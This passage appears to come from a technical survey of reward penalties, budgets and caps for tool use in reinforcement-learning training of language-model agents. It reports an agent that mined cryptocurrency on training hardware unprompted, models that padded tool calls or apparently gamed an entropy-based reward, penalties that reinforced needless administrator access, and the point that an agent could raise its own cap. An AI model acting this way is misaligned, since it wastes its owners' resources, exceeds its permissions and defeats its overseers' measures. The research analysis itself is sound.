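The two halves of that phrase point to different explanations. If mining was instrumental, it should have helped the agent reach some goal. Mining turns computing time into money, a resource Omohundro and Bostrom would expect an agent to want. But mining was a poor plan for an agent pursuing only its reward. To improve its answer, the agent would have had to spend the money on something useful before the rollout ended. The agent was also diverting processors already there for the training run, so only the proceeds of mining would have been new.

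Undirected exploration fits some of the facts better. Reinforcement learning depends on trying varied actions, and ROME had learned from about a million public code repositories, which probably included mining software. The agent could have reproduced a familiar sequence of commands in the wrong setting. The timing showed no clear pattern, which is consistent with this explanation. But mining takes several coherent steps, so the agent would have to have been trying whole learned routines rather than random commands.

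Training could then have made an accidental routine more common. If the agent mined cryptocurrency during a rollout that also passed the task's tests, training might have reinforced the mining along with the actions that solved the task, as it does with a needless search. The agent would then be repeating the mining because it had once accompanied a reward, without any interest in money. ROME's training algorithm works with chunks of interaction instead of single tokens, which may limit this accidental reinforcement but doesn't obviously prevent it.

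The agent may simply have run someone else's program without any sign that it contained mining software. The developers built many training tasks from public code. Matching the alerts to the agent's actions would not by itself show whether the mining was deliberate, but the agent's written reasoning from just before the mining began might.

Whatever the cause, the case is good evidence that an agent in training can divert valuable resources without anyone telling it to. The agent's owners bear the cost even if it had no purpose in diverting them. The developers responded by creating tasks that tempt the agent to take unsafe shortcuts, such as changing protected system files, and examples of how to complete the work safely.

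The explanations also make different predictions, which a developer could test in an isolated environment with simulated resources. One group of agents would get too little compute for their tasks and another would get plenty, and both would have a way to obtain more without permission. Agents that seek resources to complete their tasks should take them mainly when compute is scarce, and use them on those tasks. Agents that are exploring or repeating an accidental habit should take them about equally often in both groups. Measuring the rate before and during training would show whether the habit existed from the start or grew because successful rollouts happened to contain it.

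## Charging for actions in the reward

The most direct way to make an agent take fewer actions is to subtract a penalty from its reward for each one. In the earlier worked example, a penalty of 0.04 per search made three searches optimal. But a penalty affects training only through the advantages that the algorithm computes from the rewards, and that calculation can make the effect of a small penalty very large or almost zero.

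### What a price does to the update

In the earlier group of four rollouts, A and B found the answer by searching, while C and D answered wrongly without searching. Suppose each call now reduces the reward by 0.05.

| Rollout | Tool calls | Reward without charge | Advantage without charge | Reward with charge | Advantage with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +1 | 0.85 | +0.89 |
| B | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.95 | +1.11 |
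| C | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.00 |

The update now reinforces B, the successful rollout with fewer tool calls, more than A. It still reinforces A's two repeat searches, because A earned a much higher reward than the wrong rollouts. The net credit for tool calls falls only from 4 to about 3.8.

Later in training, the model may know the answer, so that all four rollouts are correct with the same numbers of calls as before. Without a charge, the model would learn nothing from this group. With the charge, the rewards are 0.85, 0.95, 1 and 1. Their standard deviation is about 0.06, and dividing by it gives advantages of −1.63, 0, +0.82 and +0.82. Rollout A lost 0.15 of its reward for two or three needless searches, yet the update discourages it more strongly than it discouraged a wrong answer in the first group. A charge of 0.005 would produce the same advantages, because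 the standard deviation would shrink in proportion to the charge.

Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, call this problem "sign reversal" because a correct rollout ends up with a negative advantage. It is reasonable to give the most wasteful of several correct rollouts a negative advantage, since the model needs some signal that the extra calls were unnecessary. The problem is that the size of that advantage no longer depends on the size of the penalty for each call.

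### How a small charge can end tool use

Suppose training consists only of groups like these two. The net credit for tool calls is about +3.8 in the mixed group and −4.9 in the all-correct one. As the model improves, all-correct groups become more common, and the updates eventually discourage tool calls on balance. The table shows the share of all-correct groups at which this happens for GRPO and for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

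| Charge per call | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43% | 85% |
| 0.005 | 45% | 98.5% |

Under GRPO, reducing the search penalty to a tenth of its size barely changes the threshold. The balance between easy and hard questions matters to the extent that the model's habits carry over from easy questions to hard ones. A model that could tell them apart perfectly would learn to search only on the hard ones.

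If the charge also applies to wrong answers, hard questions further discourage searching. When all four rollouts fail, their rewards are −0.15, −0.05, 0 and 0, and the advantages are the same as in the all-correct group. The model then learns not to search on the questions where it may need a search most. Once it has stopped calling tools, no rollout contains a successful search for the update to reinforce.

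*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model, partway through training with a conventional efficiency reward, moved towards making no tool calls. The charge is a plausible cause of this collapse, but not the only possible one. In *ParaVT* (2026), a video-analysis model's tool calls fell from 2.5 per rollout to zero within seven steps of GRPO, with no penalty on calls. A flat charge also does not always end tool use; for example, the 0.05 charge that Zeng and colleagues tested removed only about two-thirds of the calls.

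In groups that mix right and wrong answers, a charge can be too weak instead. It separated A's advantage from B's by only 0.22, while right and wrong rollouts differed by about two. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves developers with a bad choice, because a mild charge is too small to matter next to differences in accuracy and a harsh one suppresses calls that the agent needs. A combined reward can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, since at 0.05 per call, a right answer after twenty calls gets the same reward as a wrong one after none.

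They solve this by calculating two advantages. One compares all rollouts on accuracy, and the other compares only the correct rollouts on economy, using a reward of $1/(T+1)$ for $T$ calls. In the mixed group, A and B would get economy rewards of 0.25 and 0.5, and so economy advantages of −1 and +1. The developer then adds the two advantages with fixed weights, so the importance of economy no longer depends on how many answers in the group were wrong.

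Yan and colleagues report that their image-analysing agent used tools 2% of the time, compared with 98% under standard GRPO, and was more accurate. Such a low rate would be alarming in an agent that had to look up facts, but it is less surprising for questions about images, where Kim and colleagues' model also did well after it stopped using its tool.

### Charging only for success

Multiplying the reward for a right answer by a factor for economy removes the incentive to fail cheaply, because a wrong answer then earns zero however few calls it made. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, introduced an influential version called OTC, for "optimal tool calls". Let $m$ be the number of calls in a rollout and $n$ the smallest number that has yet produced a right answer to the same question. Their factor for GRPO simplifies to

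$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases}\sin\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{m+n}\right) & \text{if } n > 0,\\[2ex] \cos\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{2m+c}\right) & \text{if } n = 0,\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the maximum number of calls. When they tried adding a reward for economy instead of multiplying by it, the model raised its score by calling fewer tools without getting the answer right.

In the mixed group, $n$ is 1, and the rewards become 0.71 for A, 1 for B and 0 for the others. In the all-correct group, $n$ is 0. With a limit of four calls, the rewards are 0.59, 0.87, 1 and 1, and the advantages are −1.64, +0.02, +0.81 and +0.81, almost the same as under the flat charge. OTC therefore fixes the problem in groups where every answer is wrong, but leaves the pressure to make fewer calls almost unchanged in all-correct groups.

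The table compares models trained with OTC and with a plain outcome reward, using the same algorithm for each pair.

| Model and test | Calls, outcome reward | Calls, OTC | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, OTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions (PPO) | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| 7B, Natural Questions (PPO) | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
| 7B, HotpotQA (PPO) | 3.74 | 1.46 | 38.0% | 38.3% |
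| 1.5B, AIME 2024 (GRPO) | 2.2 | 1.1 | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 (GRPO) | 2.1 | 0.7 | 36.7% | 36.7% |

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the larger model made two-thirds fewer searches with almost no loss of accuracy, while the smaller one lost nearly five points. Wang and colleagues also rewrote the prompt for the search tests to tell the model to call tools only when necessary, so some of the reduction may come from the prompt rather than the new reward. They kept the original prompt for the mathematics tests, and calls still fell by half or more.

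OTC sets its target number of calls, $n$, from the model's own attempts. If the model once guesses an answer correctly without searching, $n$ drops to zero, and a careful rollout with three searches earns 0.59 from then on. The reward then penalizes searching on a question where it may usually be needed.

### Charging more on easy questions

Chen and colleagues designed their method, EAPO, to avoid penalizing tools on questions that the model finds hard. Alongside the forced tool-free rollouts described earlier, it applies a charge that depends on the share of rollouts that failed, $d$:

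$$\tilde R = \left[d + (1-d)\,e^{-(c - c_{\min})}\right] R.$$

Here $c$ is the number of calls in the rollout and $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number in any correct rollout. On a question that every rollout gets right, including one that uses no tools, a single call reduces the reward from 1 to 0.37. If only one rollout in sixteen is right, even two calls above the minimum could reduce the reward by no more than about 0.05.

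Compared with GRPO, EAPO made 18% fewer tool calls with both Qwen models and 25% fewer with Llama 3.1-8B. Average scores rose 7% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 54.2 to 58.2 points, and 10% with each of the other two models.

The reduction came almost entirely from search. The model's searches fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question, but its Python calls on mathematics rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99. It still made 1.01 calls per problem on school arithmetic, where the penalty should have been largest because the original model could solve 90.2% of the problems without tools. One possible reason is that the tool-free rollouts came from a prompt that prohibited tools, so the model may have learned to answer directly mainly when told to.

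Fang and Sun had more success with easy arithmetic. They penalize tool calls only in correct rollouts, and only on questions the model gets right more than 20% of the time. To avoid sign reversal, they also limit the advantage from economy to slightly less than the advantage from accuracy, plus a small constant. In an all-correct group, the advantage from accuracy is zero, so the limit equals the constant. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.02 calls per school arithmetic problem, compared with 0.83 under GRPO, and its accuracy was 92.8% instead of 91.0%. On AIME 2024 it still averaged 1.45 calls, compared with 2.02, and its accuracy was 37.1% instead of 33.8%. The model thus came much closer to using tools according to need, although its accuracy fell by 2.4 points on a third competition test.

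A developer can also fix the standard before training, so that it doesn't move as the model changes. Ye and colleagues took successful attempts at each training task and had a second model cut them down to the essential steps. The number of steps became the task's budget, $B$, though exceeding it only lowers the reward. The second model also listed the evidence that the steps should uncover. Their reward is

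$$R = \left[c + (1-c)\,b\,\text{Cov}\right]\left[1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)\right], \qquad u = \frac{S}{B} + 1 - \text{Cov},$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\text{Cov}$ is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found, and $S$ is its number of calls, with repeated calls counted twice. The constant $b$ gives a failed attempt partial credit, always too little to lift it above a success, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply the reward falls as calls increase.

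With a budget of three and $\gamma = 1$, a right answer with all the evidence earns 1 after three calls and 0.62 after six. A right answer from memory also earns 1, because missing evidence is scored as if the agent had used its whole budget. An agent that already knows the answer can therefore raise its reward to about 1.16 by finding all the evidence in two calls. The reward guards against a collapse partly by encouraging the agent to seek confirmation it may not need.

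Ye and colleagues trained three models this way, and all three kept calling tools. They tested each at two effort settings on GAIA, a set of long tasks for general assistants. In five of the six cases, the trained model succeeded more often than the original with fewer calls. In the sixth, it succeeded as often with 58.6% fewer calls. But on four other sets of questions, the trained 9-billion-parameter model answered fewer correctly than the original at both settings.

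### Paying for calls that help

Most of these charges treat a brilliant search and a pointless one alike. Ye and colleagues do reward searches that find useful evidence, but they need a list of that evidence for every training task. Li and colleagues do without such a list and judge each call by its effect on the model's own uncertainty. Their measure is entropy, which is high when a model considers many next words plausible and low when it is nearly certain of one:

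$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

They average $H$ separately over the reasoning just before and just after a call. In a preliminary test with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, entropy tended to fall after calls that GPT-4o-mini had judged useful and to rise after the others.

One version of their method, TEPO, multiplies the score for the answer by $m/n$, the share of calls that lowered entropy. If three of four calls did so, a right answer earns 0.75. Twenty calls that all lowered entropy would not reduce the score, because the reward penalizes only calls that fail to lower entropy. Compared with GRPO, this version reduced calls per question from 1.97 to 1.64 on mathematical and factual questions, with accuracy about one point lower. On harder search tasks, it reduced them from 1.77 to 1.23, with slightly higher accuracy. The paper's headline reduction of 72% is instead relative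 to the average of several baselines.

The other version pays a bonus for each call that lowers entropy. On the mathematical and factual questions, it raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.4% but doubled the number of calls to 3.99. Whether the gain in accuracy justifies the extra calls depends on the resources they use.

Bonuses can also raise tool use without much benefit. When Kim and colleagues added one for successful tool use, their image model very quickly came to rely on its tool, but using it in every rollout improved accuracy only marginally. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separated the images that a model could interpret unaided from those it couldn't. For one of its two models, a reward that encouraged tool use substantially increased calls on both. Like a flat penalty, this kind of bonus doesn't distinguish between calls the model needs and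 calls it doesn't. Kim and colleagues also tried a penalty that begins only above $N$ calls, which discourages excessive use without penalizing ordinary use.

A second model can judge directly whether each tool call is needed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues had found that irrelevant cues could trigger needless searches. They used GPT-5 Nano to judge whether calls were necessary and rewarded the agent accordingly. This eliminated the cue-driven searches without reducing task performance. The method depends on the judge being right, and running the judge takes extra compute during training.

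### A price on permissions

Charging per call can train agents to use more access than they need. Suppose eight rollouts all complete a task whose standard tool fails once, and the reward is 1 for success minus 0.05 per call. Seven rollouts call the standard tool twice and earn 0.90. One goes straight to the administrator's tool and earns 0.95. Normalized within the group, its advantage is about +2.6, while the others get about −0.4. An outcome reward without the charge would not have favored either tool, but the charge strongly reinforces needless use of administrator access to save one call.

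Yang and colleagues penalized access itself. They trained three small models with the following rewards, plus a limited adjustment for length and efficiency.

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Completes the task with standard tools only | 1 |
| Uses a high-privilege tool after trying every standard one | 0.3 |
| Fails without using a high-privilege tool | 0.1 |
| Uses a high-privilege tool before trying every standard one | −1 |

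With these numbers, an agent gets a lower reward for succeeding through early escalation than for failing. Once it has tried every standard tool, escalating gets it a slightly higher reward than giving up.

The models first learned from 1,994 worked examples, which explained how to compare privileges and when to retry, and then trained with GRPO on 1,199 other tasks. Afterwards, the rate of over-privileged selection was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B, 18.9% for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length, and 27.0% for Qwen3-8B, which had started at 64.9%. The models kept between 95.8% and 100.2% of their original scores on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic and tool selection. Prompting the models to prefer lower privileges also helped, but less so once tools began to fail.

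The improvement may depend on the kind of failure, because standard tools failed once and then worked in both training and the test. The test used new scenarios, but a model that had only learned to retry once would do well on them without learning anything about privilege. Testing the models with standard tools that fail three times, or permanently, would help show whether they had learned about privilege or only to retry once.

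The reward also wasn't enough without the worked examples. When Yang and colleagues trained one model with GRPO alone, its reward quickly fell to around zero and stayed there, apparently because the model rarely produced a successful attempt to learn from. The final rates therefore measure the combined effect of the worked examples and the penalty for actions.

### Where the price comes from

In most of these experiments, the penalty for each call is chosen by trying values and seeing how the agent behaves. A better starting point is the marginal rule, which sets the penalty to the cost of a call divided by the value of a right answer. If a search costs half a cent and a right answer is worth ten cents, the penalty should be 0.05.

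The delay a search causes can matter much more than its fee. At the average American wage used earlier, $33.54 an hour, a search that keeps someone waiting five seconds costs 4.7 cents of their time. For the ten-cent answer, the right price for that search would be about 0.52, roughly ten times the price of the same search in a job that runs overnight.

The developer has to set the penalty for each action during training, before knowing which user the agent will serve. One response is to train the agent with several penalties. Ye and colleagues put a "low" or "high" effort tag in the prompt and penalized each call more under the low tag, so the user can choose between two levels of effort without retraining the model. *ToolOrchestra* (2025), which trains a model to coordinate tools and other models, includes the user's preferences in the reward along with correctness and efficiency. According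 to *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, the resulting system outperforms general-purpose models while using a fraction of the compute.

The penalty for risk to other people is the hardest to set. Suppose that each use of an administrator account has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a million dollars of damage. The expected cost is $10 per use, far more than that of most searches, but it doesn't appear on any invoice. A training run of 64,000 rollouts that each used the account once would have a better than even chance of never encountering the accident, so the agent couldn't learn the cost from experience. Someone has to estimate it and put it in the reward, and the people who would suffer the damage usually have no part in the estimate. A user who sets the penalty for delay is choosing for themselves, but a user who sets the penalty for access could accept risks on behalf of others.

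### Pricing harms that nobody listed

Yang and colleagues could set a penalty for each permission because they had labelled every tool in advance. An agent with a command line can do damage in more ways than anyone could label. Researchers who study side effects try to solve this with a general penalty for changing the world more than the task requires.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalize an agent for making situations harder to reach. Let $\rho(s,x)$ measure how easily the agent can get from state $s$ to state $x$, with 0 meaning that it can't. If $s$ is the state after the agent's action and $s'$ is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, the penalty is

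$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\big(\rho(s',x) - \rho(s,x),\,0\big).$$

Deleting the only copy of a folder incurs a large penalty, even if nobody has told the agent that folders matter, because it makes every future that includes the folder unreachable. Moving the folder incurs almost no penalty because the agent can move it back.

The comparison with doing nothing has to be chosen carefully. Suppose an agent has to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty measures the difference from a world in which the agent never acted, an intact vase adds to the penalty, because in that world the vase breaks. The agent can then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. The stepwise version avoids this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment.

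Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measures changes in what the agent could achieve. The designer gives it a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the penalty for action $a$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i$ is how well the agent could do at goal $i$ after the action and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that creates a master password for itself can suddenly do better at many goals, and would pay for that. Relative reachability charges only for losses and would let it pass. Attainable utility preservation is therefore one of the few proposals that put a price on acquiring resources as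 such.

The original experiments used small grid worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to SafeLife, a larger simulated world where patterns grow and spread by themselves. A single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough for agents to complete their tasks with fewer side effects.

Applying these penalties to a language model with a command line is much harder. After every action, the algorithm would have to estimate how well the agent could now achieve other goals, and it is not obvious what "doing nothing" means for an agent halfway through updating a database. The penalties would also miss some harms. An agent that reads private letters leaves every state as reachable as before, and may gain no ability that the auxiliary goals measure. For permissions, a list of labelled tools is cruder, but it covers the cases it lists.

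### Gaming the measure

A penalty applies to whatever the developer counts. If the developer counts tool calls, an agent can reduce the penalty by doing more in each call. A single Python call can contain a loop that downloads a thousand pages, and with a flat penalty per call, it would be penalized the same as a call that adds two numbers.

Engineers already bundle operations on purpose. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) describes replacing common sequences of small actions with single tools, which reduced how often the agent called its language model on both benchmarks tested. This saves money because each call uses tokens, but it wouldn't lower the bill from a service that charges for each query inside the bundle.

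Agents trained with a penalty for tool calls show a mild form of the same behaviour. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one OTC agent learned to write more informative queries, so it needed fewer of them. A good penalty should encourage this. Hiding many paid queries inside one call would not be an improvement, but a study that counts only calls would record it as one.

Some of the studies also rule out the possibility that agents substitute longer thinking for calls. Chen and colleagues found that EAPO used fewer calls and fewer tokens than GRPO, and OTC's responses also became shorter during training.

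*Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi, 2025) gives clearer evidence of gaming. The researchers trained small models to write the correct tool calls for a request. When redundant calls still earned a little credit, the models added extra calls to hedge their guesses. The researchers then reduced the reward in proportion to the excess, so that making two calls where one was expected halved the credit for choosing the right tool and arguments.

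The model may have gamed the entropy measure in a subtler way. Before TEPO training, calls the judge considered useless lowered entropy by an average of 0.003 on the harder search tasks, and useful ones lowered it by 0.025. After training with the $m/n$ reward, the useless calls lowered it by 0.041, more than the useful ones had before. Yet the share of useful calls rose only from 14.0% to 16.4%. Li and colleagues take the larger drops as further evidence that the method works. The drops could also mean that the model had learned to sound more certain after any call, which would raise its reward without improving its searches.

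Even an accurate measure can lead a developer to choose the wrong agent. Wang and colleagues evaluate "tool productivity", the number of correct answers per tool call. Their smallest mathematics model got fewer AIME problems right with OTC, but its productivity rose by more than 70% because it made half as many calls. An agent that made a single call in the whole test and got one problem in ten right would have higher productivity than that model had with or without OTC.

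## Budgets and hard limits

A fixed penalty per call lets the agent choose how many calls to make, whereas a budget limits the number directly. A training algorithm can enforce a budget by searching for the penalty that produces the right number of calls.

### A price that adjusts itself

Suppose a developer is willing to pay for an average of $B$ searches per question. If $C(y)$ is the number of searches in rollout $y$, the training problem is

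$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y)] \le B.$$

The standard method subtracts any overspending from the reward at a price $\lambda$, known as the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R(y)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(y)] - B\big).$$

With $\lambda$ fixed, this is the same as a flat penalty per call, because $\lambda B$ is a constant. But here the algorithm also changes $\lambda$ during training. After each batch, it compares the average number of searches, $\bar C$, with the budget and sets

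$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar C - B)\big),$$

where $\eta$ controls how quickly the price moves. The price rises while the agent overspends and falls, at most to zero, while it underspends.

In the search example, suppose the budget is three searches, $\eta = 0.01$, and the agent makes ten searches when there is no penalty. The first update raises the penalty per search from 0 to 0.07. Only two searches are worth making at that level, so the penalty falls by 0.01 with each update until, at about 0.05, a third search becomes worthwhile. The agent then uses exactly its budget, and the penalty stops changing.

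A real agent takes many updates to change its behavior, and the penalty can rise too far in the meantime. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) applies the method to customer-service agents with a budget for the compensation they offer. Because standard updates to the penalty often oscillate and overshoot, the paper uses a rule with separate terms for the latest overspending and the total so far.

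Economists call the multiplier at the solution a shadow price, because it measures how much a slightly larger budget would be worth. *CLAUSE* (2025), which describes an agent that answers questions from a database of linked facts, uses a separate multiplier for each of several resources. The multiplier for steps measures how much accuracy the agent would gain if it could take one more step on average. In the search example, the third search adds 0.05 and a fourth would add 0.025, so the shadow price of a three-search budget lies between those figures.

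Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, used this approach to shorten mathematical reasoning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on an average budget of 2,000 tokens. On four mathematics tests, its responses became 52% shorter, averaging 2,462 tokens, while accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. (The tests allowed much longer responses than training did, which may be why the average exceeded the budget.)

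When they made the penalty proportional to length, responses collapsed early in training and the reward dropped sharply. They therefore penalized only the tokens above the budget:

$$c(y) = \max\left(\frac{L(y)-B}{B},\, 0\right),$$

where $L(y)$ is the length of the response. This kept training stable, but it removes any incentive to save tokens below the budget. A response of 1,900 tokens costs nothing, even if 300 would have been enough.

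### Where a cap and a price part company

In the search example, a hard cap of three searches per question leads to the same behaviour as any penalty between 0.025 and 0.05 per search. The gain is 0.05 from the third search and 0.025 from the fourth, so a penalty in that range makes the third search worthwhile but not the fourth.

The agent in this example also gets an easier question and a harder one, which it answers correctly from memory 95% and 20% of the time, respectively. Each search still halves the remaining chance of error.

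| Question | Right from memory | Searches at a price of 0.04 | Accuracy | Searches with a cap of three | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 95% | 0 | 95% | 3 | 99.4% |
| Original | 60% | 3 | 95% | 3 | 95% |
| Harder | 20% | 4 | 95% | 3 | 90% |

The per-search penalty gives slightly higher average accuracy than the cap (95.0% against 94.8%) with seven searches instead of nine. Under the cap, the agent wastes searches on the easy question and stops too soon on the hard one. A shared budget of seven searches for all three questions would match the penalty, because the agent could use fewer searches on one question and more on another.

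A tight budget can hurt hard tasks even if it limits only average use. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues cut theirs from 2,000 tokens to 1,000, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 83.8% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, but from 34.8% to 28.1% on the much harder AIME problems. This happened even though the model still wrote about two and a half times as many tokens per AIME problem as per MATH problem. Chen and colleagues object that uniform call limits can also hurt hard tasks.

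Developers can also use a shadow price to allocate their own training compute. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) keeps the average number of rollouts per question fixed and uses a single multiplier to move rollouts from easy questions to hard ones.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that when users set different budgets, averaging across them could let an agent exceed tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones, which doesn't help the users who set the tight ones. Two of their methods therefore learn a separate penalty for each budget, which rises if the agent exceeds that budget too often.

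### When a limit is safer than a price

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the classic analysis of this choice. It considers a regulator who can either charge producers for something or fix its amount. If the regulator knew everything, both methods could achieve the same result. They differ when the regulator has to commit in advance without knowing how much producers stand to gain.

Suppose an agent can use a shared server for a task. After $x$ hours, another hour is worth either $12 - x$ or $8 - x$ dollars, with equal probability. The agent knows which, but the server's owner doesn't. The agent's use also slows other people's work, which costs them $8 an hour on one server. On another, the cost per hour starts at zero and rises by $4 with each hour of use, as congestion builds.

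On both servers, the owner's best limit is two hours and the best price is $8 an hour. The agent always uses two hours under the limit, but under the price it uses four hours if the task is valuable and none if it isn't. The table compares each result with what an owner who knew the task's value would choose.

| Harm to others | Ideal use | Average loss with the limit | Average loss with the price |
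|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, $8 an hour | 4 hours or none | $2.00 | $0 |
| Rising by $4 with each hour | 2.4 or 1.6 hours | $0.40 | $6.40 |

Let $g$ be the rate at which the value of further use falls, $h$ the rate at which its harm rises, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of its value. In these terms, Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a price over a limit is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(g-h)}{2g^2}.$$

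In the example, $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $g = 1$, so the price is better by $2 when $h = 0$ and worse by $6 when $h = 4$. A limit is better when marginal harm rises faster than marginal value falls. Uncertainty about the value widens the gap between the two options, whichever is better. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison as long as it is unrelated to the value. If use is most valuable when it is most harmful, the case for a limit is stronger. Administrator accounts may be an example, since an agent often gains most from having one when a system is already broken.

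A fixed penalty per token works well, because the thousandth token does about as much harm as the first unless the agent is close to using up a shared quota. The same is true of each dollar spent until a purchase would empty an account that other work depends on, so a penalty on spending works best with a cap set well below that point. Irreversible actions need a hard limit, because an action such as deleting the only copy of a database does nearly all its harm the first time. That limit should usually be zero unless a person approves an exception.

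A penalty on resource use is also risky when many actions have nearly the same value, because a small error in setting the penalty then greatly changes how much the agent uses. *Green SARC* (2026) compares a hard gate with a fixed penalty when the budget is half of normal spending. As the penalty varied, the system either completed little work within budget or completed all the work over budget. No intermediate penalty kept spending near the budget.

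Weitzman found that prices do better when there are many independent producers, because a single price shifts production to those with the lowest costs. A company with hundreds of agents could use a price to direct compute to the agents that gain most from it. But this assumes that producers know their own gains. Models that call Python on problems they can solve unaided either lack this knowledge or fail to use it, so a price would help less.

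A possible compromise lets users save unused allowance for later or borrow from future allowances. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices or Quantities Can Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, found that in a simple model of pollution permits, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always did better than saving and borrowing.

### Caps in training and in service

How a training program handles a rollout that reaches its limit affects what the agent learns. Lamb and colleagues trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mostly on tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps that the agent operates by writing Python. One version of the training stopped any rollout that reached its budget. Another let the rollout continue but gave it a reward of zero if it went over.

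Agents trained by stopping the rollout when it went over budget completed tasks within budget less often than agents trained with the best method at each budget, by an average of 7.6 percentage points. With a reward of zero for overspending, the gap was only 3.3 points. A likely reason is that an agent can learn from its overlong attempts only if they are allowed to finish. A reward of −1 for overspending generally kept agents within budget most often, but the gap in completed tasks was 6.0 points, perhaps because the penalty made agents hesitant near the limit. Most of the comparisons rest on a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

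Existing caps often limit the wrong quantity. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, notes that three common frameworks for building agents limit the number of calls instead of their cost in dollars. A dollar cap also requires a good estimate of the next call's cost. In one test, a program with a crude estimate spent 168% of its cap. Another program estimated the cost from the full size of each request and stayed within the cap by refusing calls that would have exceeded it.

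Whether agents spend up to a cap depends on the kind of work. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) tested systems that keep searching for better solutions to a problem. They exceeded their budgets by 1.1% to 2.5% on average.

Agents with a definite task to finish often stop well before their budget runs out. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports results on four benchmarks with caps of $3 to $10 per task, and no capped run reached its limit. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran without a cap for comparison. On 80 terminal tasks, it spent more than $5 on one or two tasks at each effort setting, and its most expensive run cost $12.66. Caps like these protect against the rare run that spends far more than usual.

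A cap does not prevent waste below it. *ERRAND* (2026) studies agents that can use resources on "errands" to keep their stored memories up to date. One version rechecks its memories eagerly, and another weighs each errand against a price. With a cap of 24, every run of the eager version used up its allowance at some point, but no run of the priced version did. Without a cap, the eager version ran 1,201 errands and the priced version ran 186. Both versions used up their allowances only when the cap was 12 or less.

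Any cap has to be outside the agent's control, for example in the provider's billing system, because an agent that can edit its own settings could raise it.

### Telling an agent what it has left

In most of these examples, the program enforces the limit whether or not the agent knows about it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested what changes when the agent knows. They first gave two Gemini models difficult web-research questions with different caps on searches, without telling the models how many searches they had left.

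| Model | Cap | Average searches | Questions that reached the cap | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.8 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 14.0 | 0.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.2 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.8 | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 28.9 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.9 | 2.6% | 10.0% |

Doubling the cap from 50 to 100 hardly changed the number of searches, which is strong evidence that the models don't simply use as much as they are allowed. About nine in ten answers were wrong, so the models may well have stopped too early.

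The researchers then added a budget tracker that shows the agent, after every tool response, how many calls it has used and how many remain. With a cap of 100, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. With a cap of only 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the tracker scored 12.8%, about the same as with a cap of 100 and no tracker, at roughly two-thirds the cost.

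The effect was larger on 500 programming tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash had to repair faults in real software.

| Cap | Solved without tracker | Solved with tracker | Calls without tracker | Calls with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 | 45.7 |
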